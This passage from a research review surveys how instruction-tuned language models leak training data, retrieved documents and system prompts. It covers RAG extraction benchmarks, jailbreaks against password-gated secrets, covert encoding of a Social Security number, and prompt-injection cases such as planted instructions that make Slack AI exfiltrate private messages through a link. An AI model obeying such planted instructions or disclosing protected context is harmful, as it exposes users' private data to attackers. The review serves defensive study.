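(The one-query figures are for the best single prompt. A second table in the paper gives 33.6% instead of 39.0%.)

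More queries raised extraction from the original model by up to 5.4 times. However, an attack counted as successful if any of the 256 or 440 answers was right, and a real attacker would still have to find out which one. Several hundred tries also make it easier to guess email addresses from names, although Nakka and colleagues limited this by choosing people with different email domains. Phone numbers can't be guessed from names, and in a separate test on the original model, 256 queries with only a name recovered 0.5% of phone numbers.

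The further training continued pretraining rather than adding instruction tuning. GPT-J went twice through most of a set of 530,000 email texts, learning to continue them, and it had already seen Enron emails. The higher rates therefore show the effect of recent, repeated exposure to the data. Nakka and colleagues say that instruction-tuned models may behave differently.

### Extracting the instructions themselves

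In *Extracting alignment data in open models*, Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) tried to extract real instruction-tuning data from OLMo 2 13B. Developers wrap each turn of a conversation in special markers, which typically first appear in a model's training during instruction tuning. The researchers prompted the model with only the markers that come before a user's first message. The model then generated a message like those in its tuning data, often followed by an answer. The researchers repeated this a million times and compared the results with the 939,000 supervised examples that the Allen Institute had published.

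To find matches, they used an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. They counted any similarity score above 0.95 as memorised. One generated multiple-choice question scored 0.986 against a training example. Character matching gave the same pair only 0.699, below its usual threshold of 0.9, largely because the wrong options contained different numbers. They estimate that character matching misses at least 90% of the data that can be extracted.

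Whether reworded matches should count as extraction depends on the harm. A company that wants to keep its training data from competitors loses almost as much from a reworded problem as from an exact copy. A person whose phone number is in the data is harmed only if the digits are right, and the extraction rate looked negligible when measured by character matching.

Like the ROUGE-L scores, these scores mean little without a comparison to similar text kept out of training. The best matches averaged 0.892 with the full prompt and still averaged 0.857 when the prompt was a general start-of-text marker with no user turn.

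Barbero and colleagues then trained the 7B version of OLMo 2 on about 930,000 extracted examples. The resulting model did about as well as the one trained on the original data on most benchmarks, but on a test of following precise instructions it scored 50%, compared with 66% for the original. The extracted data are valuable, although a student model can also learn a great deal from answers its teacher did not memorise.

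Models can also reproduce data from reinforcement learning. Open-Reasoner-Zero 7B, which was trained with PPO, repeated some of its training questions word for word. The probability it assigned to some questions rose from about 10⁻¹¹ to 10⁻⁵ during training. Barbero and colleagues found this surprising because PPO does not directly train a model to repeat the questions.

The attack requires control over the markers, which commercial services normally add themselves. Furukawa and Oprea (2026), in *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, assumed an attacker who can only send messages and read replies. They took four models that already followed instructions and tuned them for three passes on 5,040 mathematics examples. They then asked each model for questions on about 400 topics, collecting an average of 100 replies per topic. The table shows the share of training questions that the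 models reproduced almost word for word.

| Model | Before this tuning | After ordinary tuning | After tuning with planted examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.51% | 1.84% | 6.48% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.36% | 2.31% | 2.77% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.04% | 2.38% | 8.44% |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 0.46% | 1.85% | 4.47% |

The column for models before tuning is the control that Barbero and colleagues lacked, and it shows that few of the matches were coincidences. Models tuned in the ordinary way leaked about one question in 50. Leakage increased with a larger query budget, reaching 19.3% for one Qwen2.5 7B model.

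For the last column, the attacker also contributed to the tuning data, as any user may if a company trains on conversations. The attacker added 100 examples, about 2% of the total, that taught the model to recite a question when asked for one. The model then recited other people's questions too. The best of four filters caught only 39% of the planted examples, and most of the examples it flagged were legitimate. Attackers who could write only the user's side of a conversation were less successful, extracting 3.49% from Qwen2.5 14B.

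Furukawa and Oprea trained the models to predict the instructions as well as the responses. When the loss covered only the responses, as in the supervised tuning formula given earlier, fewer instructions leaked almost word for word. Limiting the loss to responses is therefore a simple precaution, though planted examples still increased leakage in most cases.

### Does machine-written data avoid the problem?

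Many developers already use instructions written by another model, which should not contain real users' secrets. Akkus and colleagues tested whether tuning on generated data is safe and concluded that it can increase leakage of pretraining data.

In their first experiment, they had Pythia 12B continue the openings of 2,220 Enron emails and trained smaller Pythia models on the results. They then tried to extract addresses for 1,000 Enron records, counting an address as recovered if the answer was close to it. Under the most successful prompts and training settings, the number recovered rose from 36 to 52 for the smallest model and from 48 to 58 for the largest.

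Akkus and colleagues think the generated emails led Pythia to reproduce real emails it had memorized during pretraining. Alternatively, some of the test addresses may have ended up in the generated emails, because the openings of the 1,000 test records were among the prompts used to generate them. The models may also have become better at guessing an address from a name. Extraction also rose for some prompts with OPT, a model from Meta whose pretraining data contained no emails, which fits the guessing explanation better than memorization.

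In the second experiment, Akkus and colleagues did use instruction tuning. They tuned Pythia 6.9B on legal tasks and answers generated by Llama 3 8B Instruct, then ran membership inference on 100 court opinions from Pythia's pretraining data and 100 from outside it. The AUC of the loss test rose clearly in every training setting they tried, and in the worst case it rose from 0.505 to 0.849.

This result is striking because the model had seemed to reveal nothing, but the comparison was not quite fair. The tuned model received the opinions inside an instruction template, while the base model received them without one. Testing the base model with the same template would show how much of the rise came from tuning.

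Neither experiment measured whether the generated instructions leaked. If they contain no real person's details, leaking them harms nobody's privacy. The privacy risk is greater when the model that generated them was trained on private conversations, because it may copy those conversations into its output.

### Training with a privacy guarantee

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can affect the trained model. In ordinary training, each example produces a gradient, which is the change to the weights that would most quickly reduce the loss on that example. Private training shortens any gradient longer than a limit $C$, which researchers call clipping, and adds random noise before updating the weights. For a batch of $B$ examples with gradients $g_i$, the update uses

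$$\tilde g=\frac{1}{B}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{B} g_i\cdot\min\left(1,\frac{C}{\lVert g_i\rVert}\right)+\text{noise}\right)$$

If $C$ is 1, a gradient of length 4 shrinks to a quarter of its size. This limits how much an unusual record, such as one with a rare name and address, can change the weights, and the noise masks much of its remaining effect.

The guarantee compares two datasets, $D$ and $D'$, that differ by one record. For any set $S$ of possible trained models, the training procedure $M$ must satisfy

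$$\Pr[M(D)\in S]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S]+\delta$$

A smaller $\varepsilon$ means stronger protection, and $\delta$ is a tiny allowance for failure. Ignoring $\delta$, including a record can make an outcome at most about 1.1 times as likely when $\varepsilon$ is 0.1. The factor rises to 18 at 2.91 and nearly 400 at 5.98. An attacker who began with even odds that a record was in the data could in theory become 95% sure at 2.91 and over 99% sure at 5.98.

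These are worst-case limits, and real attacks usually achieve much less. Yu and colleagues found that text generators trained without differential privacy could leak training examples, while privately trained ones did not. However, *Privacy in Fine-tuning Large Language Models*, a 2024 survey by Du, Liu and colleagues, cites evidence that differential privacy reduces the extraction of PII from tuned models but does not eliminate it.

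Yu and colleagues also measured the loss in quality, using 180,000 real instructions from Chatbot Arena. They tuned LLaMA 7B in several ways and used GPT-4 to compare each version's responses with those of a LLaMA 7B tuned on public instructions. A win rate of 50% means no improvement over that baseline.

| Tuning data and method | ε | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Real instructions, ordinary training | No guarantee | 68.9% |
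| Real instructions, private training | 5.94 | 60.7% |
| Synthetic instructions from a private generator | 5.98 | 67.8% |
| Synthetic instructions from a private generator | 2.91 | 65.6% |

Yu and colleagues privately trained a larger model to write synthetic instructions, had it write a million, and kept 180,000 whose mix of topics matched a noisy count of topics in the real instructions. GPT-3.5 wrote the responses. The final tuning could then use ordinary training, because further processing of a private result cannot weaken its guarantee. Using the synthetic instructions lost only about 6% of the gain from using the real ones, while private training on the real instructions lost over 40% at nearly the same $\varepsilon$. They suggest that the synthetic instructions worked better because the responses, which are much longer than the instructions, did not need to be protected.

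The small loss may not be typical of differential privacy. *Setting ε is not the Issue in Differential Privacy* (2025) estimates that differentially private language models are about five years behind models trained without it. Later methods may narrow the gap. The method in *Efficient Differentially Private Fine-Tuning of LLMs via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) beat earlier techniques at every privacy level tested, but the paper measured how well a model predicts text, which is only loosely related to how well it follows instructions.

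Even a strong privacy guarantee does not cover every risk. Private training does not stop human annotators from reading the real instructions. With the synthetic method, annotators see only generated instructions, but the company still needs the originals to train the generator. Yu and colleagues' guarantee also applies to each instruction rather than each person. If someone mentions an illness in ten instructions, the worst-case $\varepsilon$ for that person is ten times as large, so a value of about 3 becomes about 30, which is almost no guarantee. A guarantee for the tuning data also does not cover pretraining text or the model's current input.

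## Does good instruction following leak what is in the context?

A hospital's AI assistant can repeat patients' notes it never trained on if a search step has put them in its input and someone asks for them.

In a 2024 comparison of base and tuned versions of the same models, the tuned versions copied out far more of their input on request. Later results are more mixed. Some models that follow instructions very well still refuse some of these requests, and following instructions well can also mean obeying a developer's instruction to keep a document private.

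### From a stored document to an answer

He, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *External Data Extraction Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models*, describe the standard design of retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). A developer stores a collection of documents, often cut into passages called chunks. An embedding model turns each chunk $d$ into a list of numbers $e_d$. When a user asks a question $q$, the same model turns it into a list $e_q$, and the system scores every chunk by how closely the two lists point in the same direction:

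$$\text{sim}(q,d)=\frac{e_q\cdot e_d}{\lVert e_q\rVert\,\lVert e_d\rVert}$$

The system takes the $k$ chunks with the highest scores and joins them, end to end, with the developer's system prompt $p_s$ and the question. The model then writes its answer from the combined text:

$$p_s\oplus d_1\oplus\dots\oplus d_k\oplus q$$

Suppose a patient asks a clinic's AI assistant about a drug's side effects, and the system retrieves notes on five other patients who took it as the closest matches. The system is designed to do this, because the model needs the notes to answer well. But if the patient also asks it to repeat everything that came before the question, a model that follows instructions well copies out the notes.

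The model receives the notes and the question as parts of one long text. The rule that it may use the notes but not display them comes only from its training and perhaps a line in the system prompt. The system prompt is part of the same text, so the same request can expose it too.

### Open models and custom GPTs in 2024

Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Follow My Instruction and Spill the Beans*, tested this on ten open instruction-tuned models, all now superseded. Their document store held 1,165 Wikipedia articles created after 1 November 2023, which the models were unlikely to have seen in training. They sent 230 unrelated questions, each with a request to copy the preceding text, and used ROUGE-L, scaled here from 0 to 100, to measure how much each answer overlapped with the retrieved text.

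Most of the models copied nearly everything. Llama 2 Chat scored 80.4 at 7 billion parameters, 83.6 at 13 billion and 89.6 at 70 billion, and Qwen1.5 Chat 72B scored 99.2. SOLAR 10.7B had the lowest score, 46.1. The Llama 2 Chat scores rose by 9.4 points on average when the document store held the Harry Potter novels, which were easier to copy because the models had probably seen them in training.

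Qi and colleagues also ran the attack on the base versions of four models: Llama 2 7B and 13B, Mistral 7B and Mixtral 8x7B. Tuning raised the score by an average of 65.76 points. The four tuned versions averaged about 81 in the main test. If the settings were the same, the base models averaged about 15. Common words alone could produce that score, so the base models had copied very little.

This is one of the largest effects of tuning in the literature on these weaknesses, and I expect it to hold up. However, the attack was an instruction, which base models seldom follow. A base model that saw a few examples of copying might well have copied too, as Llama 2 Base 13B did after examples of disclosure. The result therefore shows that tuning lets an attacker get the context by asking for it, but it doesn't show that base models protect the context.

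The set-up Qi and colleagues describe also gave the models no reason to withhold the articles, since there is nothing improper about asking an assistant to repeat an encyclopedia entry. However, they found that prompts stressing safety worked well as a defence when combined with methods that stop a model from favouring text at particular positions in its input.

The attack also worked on commercial products. In March 2024, Qi and colleagues randomly picked 25 custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT that people set up with their own instructions and files. All 25 leaked stored text within two queries, and the researchers could extract the system prompt of every one they tried. With 100 queries, they recovered 41% of a 77,000-word book (about 32,000 words) and 3% of a 1,569,000-word collection (about 47,000 words). The larger collection therefore leaked more text, despite the lower percentage.

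### Finding the documents and repeating them

To extract documents from a RAG system, an attacker must make the search step fetch documents it has not fetched before and make the model repeat them. Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026) measured these two tasks separately in *LeakDojo*. They ran six published attacks on RAG systems built from 14 tuned models, with four document collections (science, medicine, finance and the Enron emails). The attacker could only send questions and read answers.

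Each attack had $N=200$ queries, and each query fetched up to $k=5$ documents, so a perfect attack would leak 1,000 different documents. With $C_i$ for the documents that query $i$ fetched and $L_i$ for those that the answer leaked, two of the measures are

$$\text{coverage}=\frac{\left|\bigcup_i C_i\right|}{kN}\qquad\text{leakage}=\frac{\left|\bigcup_i L_i\right|}{kN}$$

A document counts as leaked if the answer reproduces more than half of its words in order. The third measure, triggering, is the share of queries whose answer leaks at least one document.

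Leakage was close to triggering times coverage. On the science collection SciFact, one simple attack on Google's Gemini-3-flash had 99.0% triggering and 37.7% coverage. Their product is 37.3%, matching the observed leakage. For DeepSeek-V3, the same attack had almost the same coverage, 34.4%, but only 2.8% triggering. The product is 1.0%, and the observed leakage was 1.1%. The search step fetched about as many documents for both models, so nearly all the difference in leakage came from whether the model repeated them.

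The rule follows partly from the definitions. If every successful query leaks all five of its documents, and success does not depend on which documents they are, leakage must equal the product. The experiment shows that real models come close to meeting these conditions. They usually repeat whole documents or nothing. When Zhang and colleagues raised the share of a document that had to appear in the answer to count as leaked from 30% to 90%, the leakage of OpenAI's o4-mini under one attack fell only from 52.1% to 52.0%.

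The rule can also fail. For GPT-5.1 on SciFact, under an attack called RAG-Thief, the product is 4.4% but the observed leakage was 9.9%. RAG-Thief uses earlier answers to write new queries, so it may have succeeded mostly on queries that fetched new documents.

These percentages are shares of the documents that 200 queries could fetch, which may be a small part of the collection. The 37.3% on SciFact is about 373 of 5,183 documents. The highest figure in the main tests, 88.3% for Gemini-3-flash on the Enron emails, is about 883 of 577,401. In a longer run, one attack's coverage rose from 30.4% after 500 queries to 83.7% after 6,000.

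### Do better instruction followers leak more?

Zhang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.578 (p = 0.039) between triggering and a model's score on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit. They suggest that stronger models may be more vulnerable because they follow instructions better.

The correlation of 0.578 is moderate and rather uncertain. IFEval scores account for about a third of the variation in triggering. The p-value is consistent with a sample of 13 models, which would give a 95% confidence interval of about 0.04 to 0.86.

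The correlation also does not isolate the effect of tuning. Every model in the comparison was already tuned, and the models also differ in size, developer, pretraining data and safety training. A developer who puts more work into instruction following may put more or less into refusals, and the correlation cannot separate the effects of the two.

The results for single attacks make me doubt that there is one general relationship. The table gives triggering on the Enron emails for three of the six attacks.

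| Model | IFEval score | TGTB | RAG-Thief | PoR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-flash | 92.5 | 88.5% | 61.0% | 100% |
| o4-mini | 91.5 | 31.7% | 46.7% | 88.4% |
| Qwen-3-8B | 86.5 | 14.0% | 97.5% | 87.5% |
| GPT-5.1 | 86.3 | 84.5% | 4.0% | 99.0% |
| Qwen-3-235B | 85.2 | 0.5% | 98.5% | 58.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 76.2 | 0.2% | 97.3% | 12.0% |

Under PoR, the better instruction followers leaked more often. But under RAG-Thief, DeepSeek-V3, which had the lowest IFEval score, leaked on 97.3% of queries, while GPT-5.1 leaked on 4.0%. Strong models can resist some of these requests, and Qwen-3-235B and DeepSeek-V3 resisted TGTB almost completely. However, each of the six models leaked on at least 88% of queries under one of the three attacks. All three attacks ask for roughly the same thing in different words, so the models seem to have learned to refuse certain wordings more than to protect the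 documents.

Comparing models from one family removes some of the differences between developers. Of four sizes of Qwen-2.5, the 7-billion-parameter version had the lowest IFEval score, 71.9. But in additional tests on the medical collection, it leaked more often than the 32B and 72B versions under four of the six attacks, and all four sizes leaked on more than 90% of queries under the other two. The higher leakage from the smaller model also differs from Qi and colleagues' results, in which larger Llama 2 models copied more.

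### Faithful answers and copied documents

RAG developers want answers that stick to the retrieved documents, a property called faithfulness. Zhang and colleagues found that more faithful systems also tended to leak more, which they call a trade-off between usefulness and privacy.

The clearest case is a summariser, an extra model that extracts the relevant parts of each document before the main model reads it. On SciFact with Gemma-3-27B, adding a summariser cut leakage from 20.2% to 0.9%, but the faithfulness score fell from 86.4% to 41.4%. On the financial collection, leakage fell from 39.2% to 8.5% and faithfulness fell only from 89.6% to 78.5%, a trade-off many developers would probably accept.

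Two other common additions did not help. A reranker, which reorders the search results, made almost no difference. A rewriter, which turns the user's question into several search queries, raised coverage and made it steadier, so even badly chosen questions fetched many documents.

More faithful models do not always leak more. With a reranker on SciFact, Moonshot's Kimi-K2 had a faithfulness score of 77.8% and leaked 0.9%, while Qwen-3-32B scored 75.2% and leaked 5.0%. A model can stay faithful to a document without copying it by paraphrasing its facts. That may be enough for a publisher, but it does little for a patient whose diagnosis appears in the paraphrase, and a measure that counts copied words would miss the disclosure.

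### Secrets that some users may have

So far, "following instructions" has meant following the user's instructions. A developer's system prompt also contains instructions, and a model that followed them perfectly would withhold confidential information from anyone not authorized to see it. Sam, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Language Model Reasoning about Confidential Information*, tested whether models do this in 500 scenarios. Each system prompt gave the model a password and confidential information, and told it to release the information only to users who supplied the password.

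The table shows how often selected models got each half of the task right, first with ordinary requests and then with the requests wrapped in a fixed jailbreak text. Withholding counts as correct only if the answer contains neither the secret nor the password.

| Model | Withholds, ordinary | Releases, ordinary | Withholds, jailbreak | Releases, jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 99.4% | 58.4% | 50.6% | 72.8% |
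| Qwen-3 14B | 94.4% | 92.6% | 15.0% | 90.0% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 83.4% | 100% | 37.8% |
| o3 | 100% | 90.2% | 100% | 90.2% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 100% | 94.8% | 40.4% | 95.8% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 99.8% | 95.4% | 97.8% | 96.0% |

GPT-4o never gave the secret to the wrong person, but under the jailbreak it also refused most people who had the password. A privacy test with no authorised users would have missed these refusals and given GPT-4o a perfect score. Sam and colleagues suggest that OpenAI's models may have learned to refuse anything that resembles a known jailbreak.

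Gemini-2.5-Pro and o3 did well on both halves. They followed both the developer's rule and the user's request, so here good instruction following protected the secret. Whether obedience causes leaks depends partly on whose instruction the model obeys when two conflict.

The release figures may be a little too low. Sam and colleagues looked for exact matches, so a paraphrased answer counted as a failure. They also cut answers off after 100 tokens, or 400 for reasoning models. They found that switching on a model's reasoning helped authorised users but tended to make the model worse at withholding information, and that the written reasoning often contained the secret.

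### Was the warning sign there before tuning?

Tuned models refuse some leakage attacks, but their ability to tell an attack from an ordinary question does not seem to come from tuning. In *The Model's Tell*, the detector worked almost as well on base models as on their tuned versions.

The detector adds a short sentence to the end of the input, worded as the model's statement that it will disclose the protected text. It then reads the probability that the model assigns to each token of that sentence, without having the model generate any text, and a very small neural network turns these probabilities into a risk score.

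Tuning slightly weakened the signal for system prompts but strengthened it for retrieved documents. For system prompts, the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 14B and Gemma 4 31B averaged 0.996 and the tuned versions 0.985, on a scale where 0.5 is chance. For retrieved documents, the base versions averaged 0.966 and the tuned versions 0.997.

These scores show that attacks and harmless questions affect a model's predictions differently. They don't measure how much text the model leaks, and some of the difference has little to do with leakage. When the researchers used a sentence about planning a weekend trip instead, the detector still scored between 0.64 and 0.83 on new attacks against new system prompts.

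The evidence of a link to behaviour is better in tuned Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers took the average difference between its internal activations on successful and failed attacks as a direction. Pushing the model along that direction generally raised both the risk score and the amount of protected text in its answers, and pushing it the other way lowered both. Repeating this on the base version would show whether the signal already affects what the model writes before tuning, or whether tuning creates that link.

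### Secrets that show in other answers

A model can refuse every direct request for a secret and still reveal it. In *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026) gave eight commercial models a secret number and told them to keep it private. Together, the models refused all 160 direct requests for the number. The researchers then asked for something harmless, such as a list of random numbers, and tried to infer the secret from the reply.

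This can work because a model that is guarding a number tends to avoid it. Suppose that it writes 1,000 random two-digit numbers, with every value from 00 to 99 equally likely. Each value should appear about ten times, and the chance that a particular one never appears is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. A missing value would therefore be a strong clue. Fairoze and colleagues call this avoidance suppression and measure it as

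$$1-\frac{P(\text{secret})}{P_{\text{uniform}}}$$

For a two-digit number, $P_{\text{uniform}}$ is 1%. If the secret makes up 0.37% of the numbers in a model's replies, suppression is 0.63. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had an average suppression of 0.63.

Real models do not choose numbers evenly, so the researchers trained a decoder for each model on replies written with secrets the researchers had chosen. The best decoders recovered every two-digit secret in the test from Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They recovered 82% of four-digit secrets exactly from Claude Opus 4.6 and 44% from Gemini 3.1 Pro. GPT-5.4 nano and Grok 4.1 Fast leaked no measurable information about secrets of four or more digits.

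More forceful instructions made the leak worse in some models. The table shows how often the decoder got each digit of a two-digit secret right under four wordings of the instruction, where chance is 10%.

| Model | Long formal policy | Standard instruction | One-line instruction | Note in a memory file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 64.3% | 43.3% | 5.4% | 4.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 61.8% | 42.0% | 17.0% | 8.3% |
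| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68.3% | 70.3% | 69.5% | 65.6% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 5.8% | 5.1% | 4.6% | 4.0% |

A sternly worded policy made Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 avoid the number more, which left a clearer trace. Gemini 3.1 Pro avoided it almost completely under every wording.

The decoder was trained only on replies written under the standard instruction. An attacker who retrained it for the one-line instruction might do better than 5%, so the low figures may understate the leakage. The decoder's training does not easily explain the rise under the formal policy, since it had never seen that wording either. But each figure is based on only ten secrets. I also would not drop confidentiality instructions because of these results, since they may still be needed to make a model refuse direct requests.

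It is unclear how far the problem extends beyond numbers. Leakage was greatest when prompts asked for lists of numbers, and open-ended writing revealed nothing detectable about two-digit secrets. But when the secret was a single digit and the prompts were real users' requests, a decoder identified the digit from Claude Opus 4.6's answers 61% of the time, even after the researchers had deleted every digit from those answers.

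Fairoze and colleagues also followed one open model, OLMo-3-32B-Think, through its training and measured how uncertain the decoder remained about a two-digit secret. With no leakage, all 100 values are equally likely and the uncertainty is 6.64 bits. The measured uncertainty was 2.91 bits for the base model, equivalent to choosing among seven or eight values, and 1.37 bits after the last stage, equivalent to two or three. Supervised tuning reduced it by 0.98 bits and the final reinforcement learning by 0.52, while DPO made no clear difference.

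Further training made this model leak more, as we would expect if better instruction following increases leakage. But the base model already leaked 3.73 bits, more than twice what all the later stages added. Perhaps it repeated the number in its context. A decoder can infer the number whether a model repeats it or avoids it.

### How far filters held

Developers can also use filters to block suspicious requests before they reach the model, or to block answers that copy too much. Zhang and colleagues tested several filters on DeepSeek-V3 with the financial documents. The table gives the range of leakage across the six attacks, first as published and then with a new instruction whose purpose was less obvious.

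| Filter | Published attacks | New instruction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.3–57.5% | Not reported |
| GPT-4.1-mini checks the request | 0.2–2.0% | 11.3–51.7% |
| Prompt Guard 2 checks the request | 0.1–12.4% | 10.1–52.1% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 7.3–56.8% | 11.3–58.5% |
| GPT-4.1-mini, plus a check for copied text in the answer | Not reported | 3.2–22.3% |

Two of the request filters stopped nearly all of the published attacks but failed against the new instruction. Llama Guard 3 hardly helped in either case, probably because developers use it to catch harmful content and a request to repeat documents does not look harmful. Checking the answer as well as the request cut leakage by more than half but did not stop it.

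He and colleagues saw the same thing with the models' own refusals. Claude 3.7 Sonnet leaked nothing under the earlier attacks they tried, and a simple instruction not to disclose the documents was often enough to stop those attacks on other models. But their new attack extracted 35% of the data from a system built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so zero leakage under published attacks is weak evidence that a model will resist new ones.

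The detector in *The Model's Tell* generalised better. It caught 96.3% of attacks unlike those it had trained on, at a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of harmless prompts. Prompt Guard 2 caught 33.3% as released and 85.4% after further training on leakage attacks. The new detector added only about 10 milliseconds per request.

The detector was weak against attackers who knew how it worked. It caught 78% of the successful leaks from attacks designed without regard to it, but 8% of those from attacks designed to get past it. Adding a second detector with a different sentence brought the figure back to 98%, though it fell to 76% when the attacker targeted both.

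False alarms also matter because people often have good reasons to ask for exact copying. The researchers wrote 550 harmless requests about user-supplied text, many of which asked for the exact wording. The detector wrongly flagged 5.6% of them on Llama 3.1 8B and 22.2% on GLM-5.2, a much larger open model. A different sentence reduced the GLM-5.2 rate to 9.6%.

Filters on the answer have a harder limit, because the answer can contain a secret in a form the filter doesn't recognise. In their last experiment, Fairoze and colleagues put a nine-digit Social Security number in the files of a personal assistant. Neither Claude Opus 4.6 nor Gemini 3.1 Pro disclosed it in about 350 direct requests each. Disguised instructions to encode the digits in an innocent-looking reply recovered the whole number in 52 of 70 trials with Claude and 29 of 70 with Gemini. A filter searching for the number could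 have caught it in 69 of Claude's trials, where Claude also wrote it out plainly, but would have found nothing in Gemini's. It is safer to check what a user may see before the search step runs, and to leave everything else out of the model's input.

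## Why do tuned models obey instructions planted in text they process?

With prompt injection, an attacker can steal a secret without talking to the assistant. *SecAlign* (Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2024) describes a case that the security firm PromptArmor demonstrated on Slack AI, the assistant in a workplace messaging service. The attacker posted an instruction in a public channel. When a colleague later asked the assistant about a confidential message in a private channel, the search step fetched both that message and the attacker's post, and the model followed the attacker's instruction. It put the confidential text into a link, which sent the text to the attacker when the colleague clicked it.

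The colleague and the assistant were both allowed to read the private message. The assistant failed by following instructions from the wrong person. Ordinary instruction tuning does little to prevent this, because it rewards a model for following instructions without teaching it whose instructions to follow. Developers can also train models to make that distinction, which stops most simple attacks, but determined attackers still often succeed.

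### One stream of text

A model gets instructions and data as one sequence of tokens. *StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) compares this to early payphones, which signalled that a caller had hung up by playing a 2,600 Hz tone on the same line that carried the voice. A toy whistle from a cereal box made the same tone, so people used it to get free calls. Databases later had the same flaw when programs pasted users' text into commands. Engineers fixed both flaws by sending commands and data separately.

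Chat models receive markers that show where each speaker's text begins. These markers are tokens like any others, and they affect the model only to the extent that it has learned their meaning in training.

Suppose a user asks a model to summarise the minutes of a parents' meeting, and the minutes include the line "Please send Anna a list of your favourite biscuits by Friday." A good summary might mention that Anna is collecting suggestions. A model that treats the line as a request to itself will write a list of biscuits.

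In nearly all ordinary tuning examples, the only instruction in the input comes from the user. "Follow the user's instructions" and "follow any instruction in the input" then lead to the same responses and the same loss, so training doesn't favour the first rule over the second. The rules lead to different responses only when the text being processed contains someone else's instruction.

Real models make this mistake with harmless text. In *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?*, Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024) told Microsoft's Phi-3-medium to summarise some emails and never to act on requests inside them. One email asked for a confirmation, and the model tried to send one.

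*StruQ* calls standard instruction tuning "a core contributor" to the problem. It doesn't test untuned base models, but it cites an earlier defence, Jatmo, that supports the claim. Jatmo trains a base model to do a single task without teaching it to follow instructions in general. Planted instructions then succeed less than 1% of the time, but the developer needs a new model for every task.

### Do better instruction followers do worse?

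*Evaluating the Instruction-Following Robustness of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2023) tested eight tuned models, all now obsolete. The researchers gave each model a question and a search result that contained the answer. At the end of the search result, they added a second, harmless question that the text also answered. The system prompt told the models to ignore instructions in the search results.

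Let $A$ be a model's accuracy on the user's question without the planted one, $A'$ its accuracy with it, and $B'$ its accuracy on the planted question. The two measures are

$$\text{performance drop rate}=\frac{A-A'}{A}\qquad\text{instruction discrimination rate}=\frac{A'}{A'+B'}$$

If accuracy on the user's question falls from 80% to 40% and the model answers the planted question correctly 20% of the time, the drop rate is 0.5 and the discrimination rate is 0.67. Robust models have a low drop rate and a high discrimination rate.

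Skill at following instructions did not predict robustness in either direction. GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 2 were the most robust, followed by Vicuna 33B. Llama 2 70B Chat and Zephyr 7B were among the least robust, although they had two of the best scores (92.7% and 90.6%) on AlpacaEval, a test of general instruction following. Alpaca 7B did badly on both robustness and AlpacaEval (26.5%).

When Li, Peng and colleagues added a phrase before the planted question telling the model to disregard what came before, the three most robust models got worse and the least robust hardly changed. They suggest that models that understand the prompt better are easier to compromise in this way. That may be right, but the least robust models were already answering the planted question, so they had less room to get worse.

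Zverev and colleagues measured separation more directly, with 9,160 test items. In one, the model must judge the sentiment of a text about a product launch, and the text ends by asking for the word for a group of crows. If "murder" appears in the response, the model has answered the stray question. The researchers put each stray question once among the instructions, where the model should answer it, and once in the data, where it should not. The separation score is

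$$\frac{\text{items where the word appears only when the question is an instruction}}{\text{items where the word appears when the question is an instruction}}$$

The usefulness score is the percentage of questions a model answers when they appear among the instructions. The separation score is the percentage of those answered questions that the model does not answer when they appear in the data. If a model answers 80 of 100 questions among the instructions, and 60 of those 80 in the data, its usefulness is 80% and its separation is 20/80, or 25%.

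| Model | Separation, plain prompt | Separation, best prompt | Separation, after fine-tuning | Usefulness, plain prompt | Usefulness, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 56.6% | 89.5% | Not tested | 79.2% | Not tested |
| GPT-4 | 20.8% | 95.3% | Not tested | 83.3% | Not tested |
| Gemma 2B | 73.2% | 92.4% | 95.0% | 36.7% | 30.1% |
| Gemma 7B | 56.9% | 56.9% | 96.4% | 46.7% | 64.7% |
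| Llama 2 7B | 44.3% | 62.6% | 93.3% | 83.3% | 16.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 30.8% | 49.8% | 98.4% | 86.0% | 51.6% |

With a plain prompt, the larger or newer model in each family was worse at separating instructions from data. Zverev and colleagues suspect that weaker models struggle to do two tasks at once and so skip the one planted in the text. If so, this is another case where a model looks cautious because it is less capable.

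The plain test is also rather harsh, because the data sat in the user's turn and developers train models to do what users ask. GPT-4's separation rose from 21% to 95% when the prompt marked the data and included a rule against following instructions in it, so GPT-4 could mostly tell instructions from data when given that rule. However, GPT-4 also helped to write the test items, which may have raised its score. The open models gained less from better prompts. Fine-tuning raised the average separation of seven open models from 37.5% to 95.5%, but their average usefulness fell from 67.8% to 50.0%.

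Meta's models show the same tendency as GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. In *Meta-SecAlign*, Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) compared three models, listed here from weakest to strongest at following instructions: Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.3 70B. Llama 3.3 70B had the highest attack success rate on every benchmark in the comparison. However, three models is a small sample, and the comparison assumes that Meta trained them in similar ways.

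Models that were better at following instructions were often worse at resisting planted ones, at least when developers had not specially trained them to resist them.

### Ranking instructions by source

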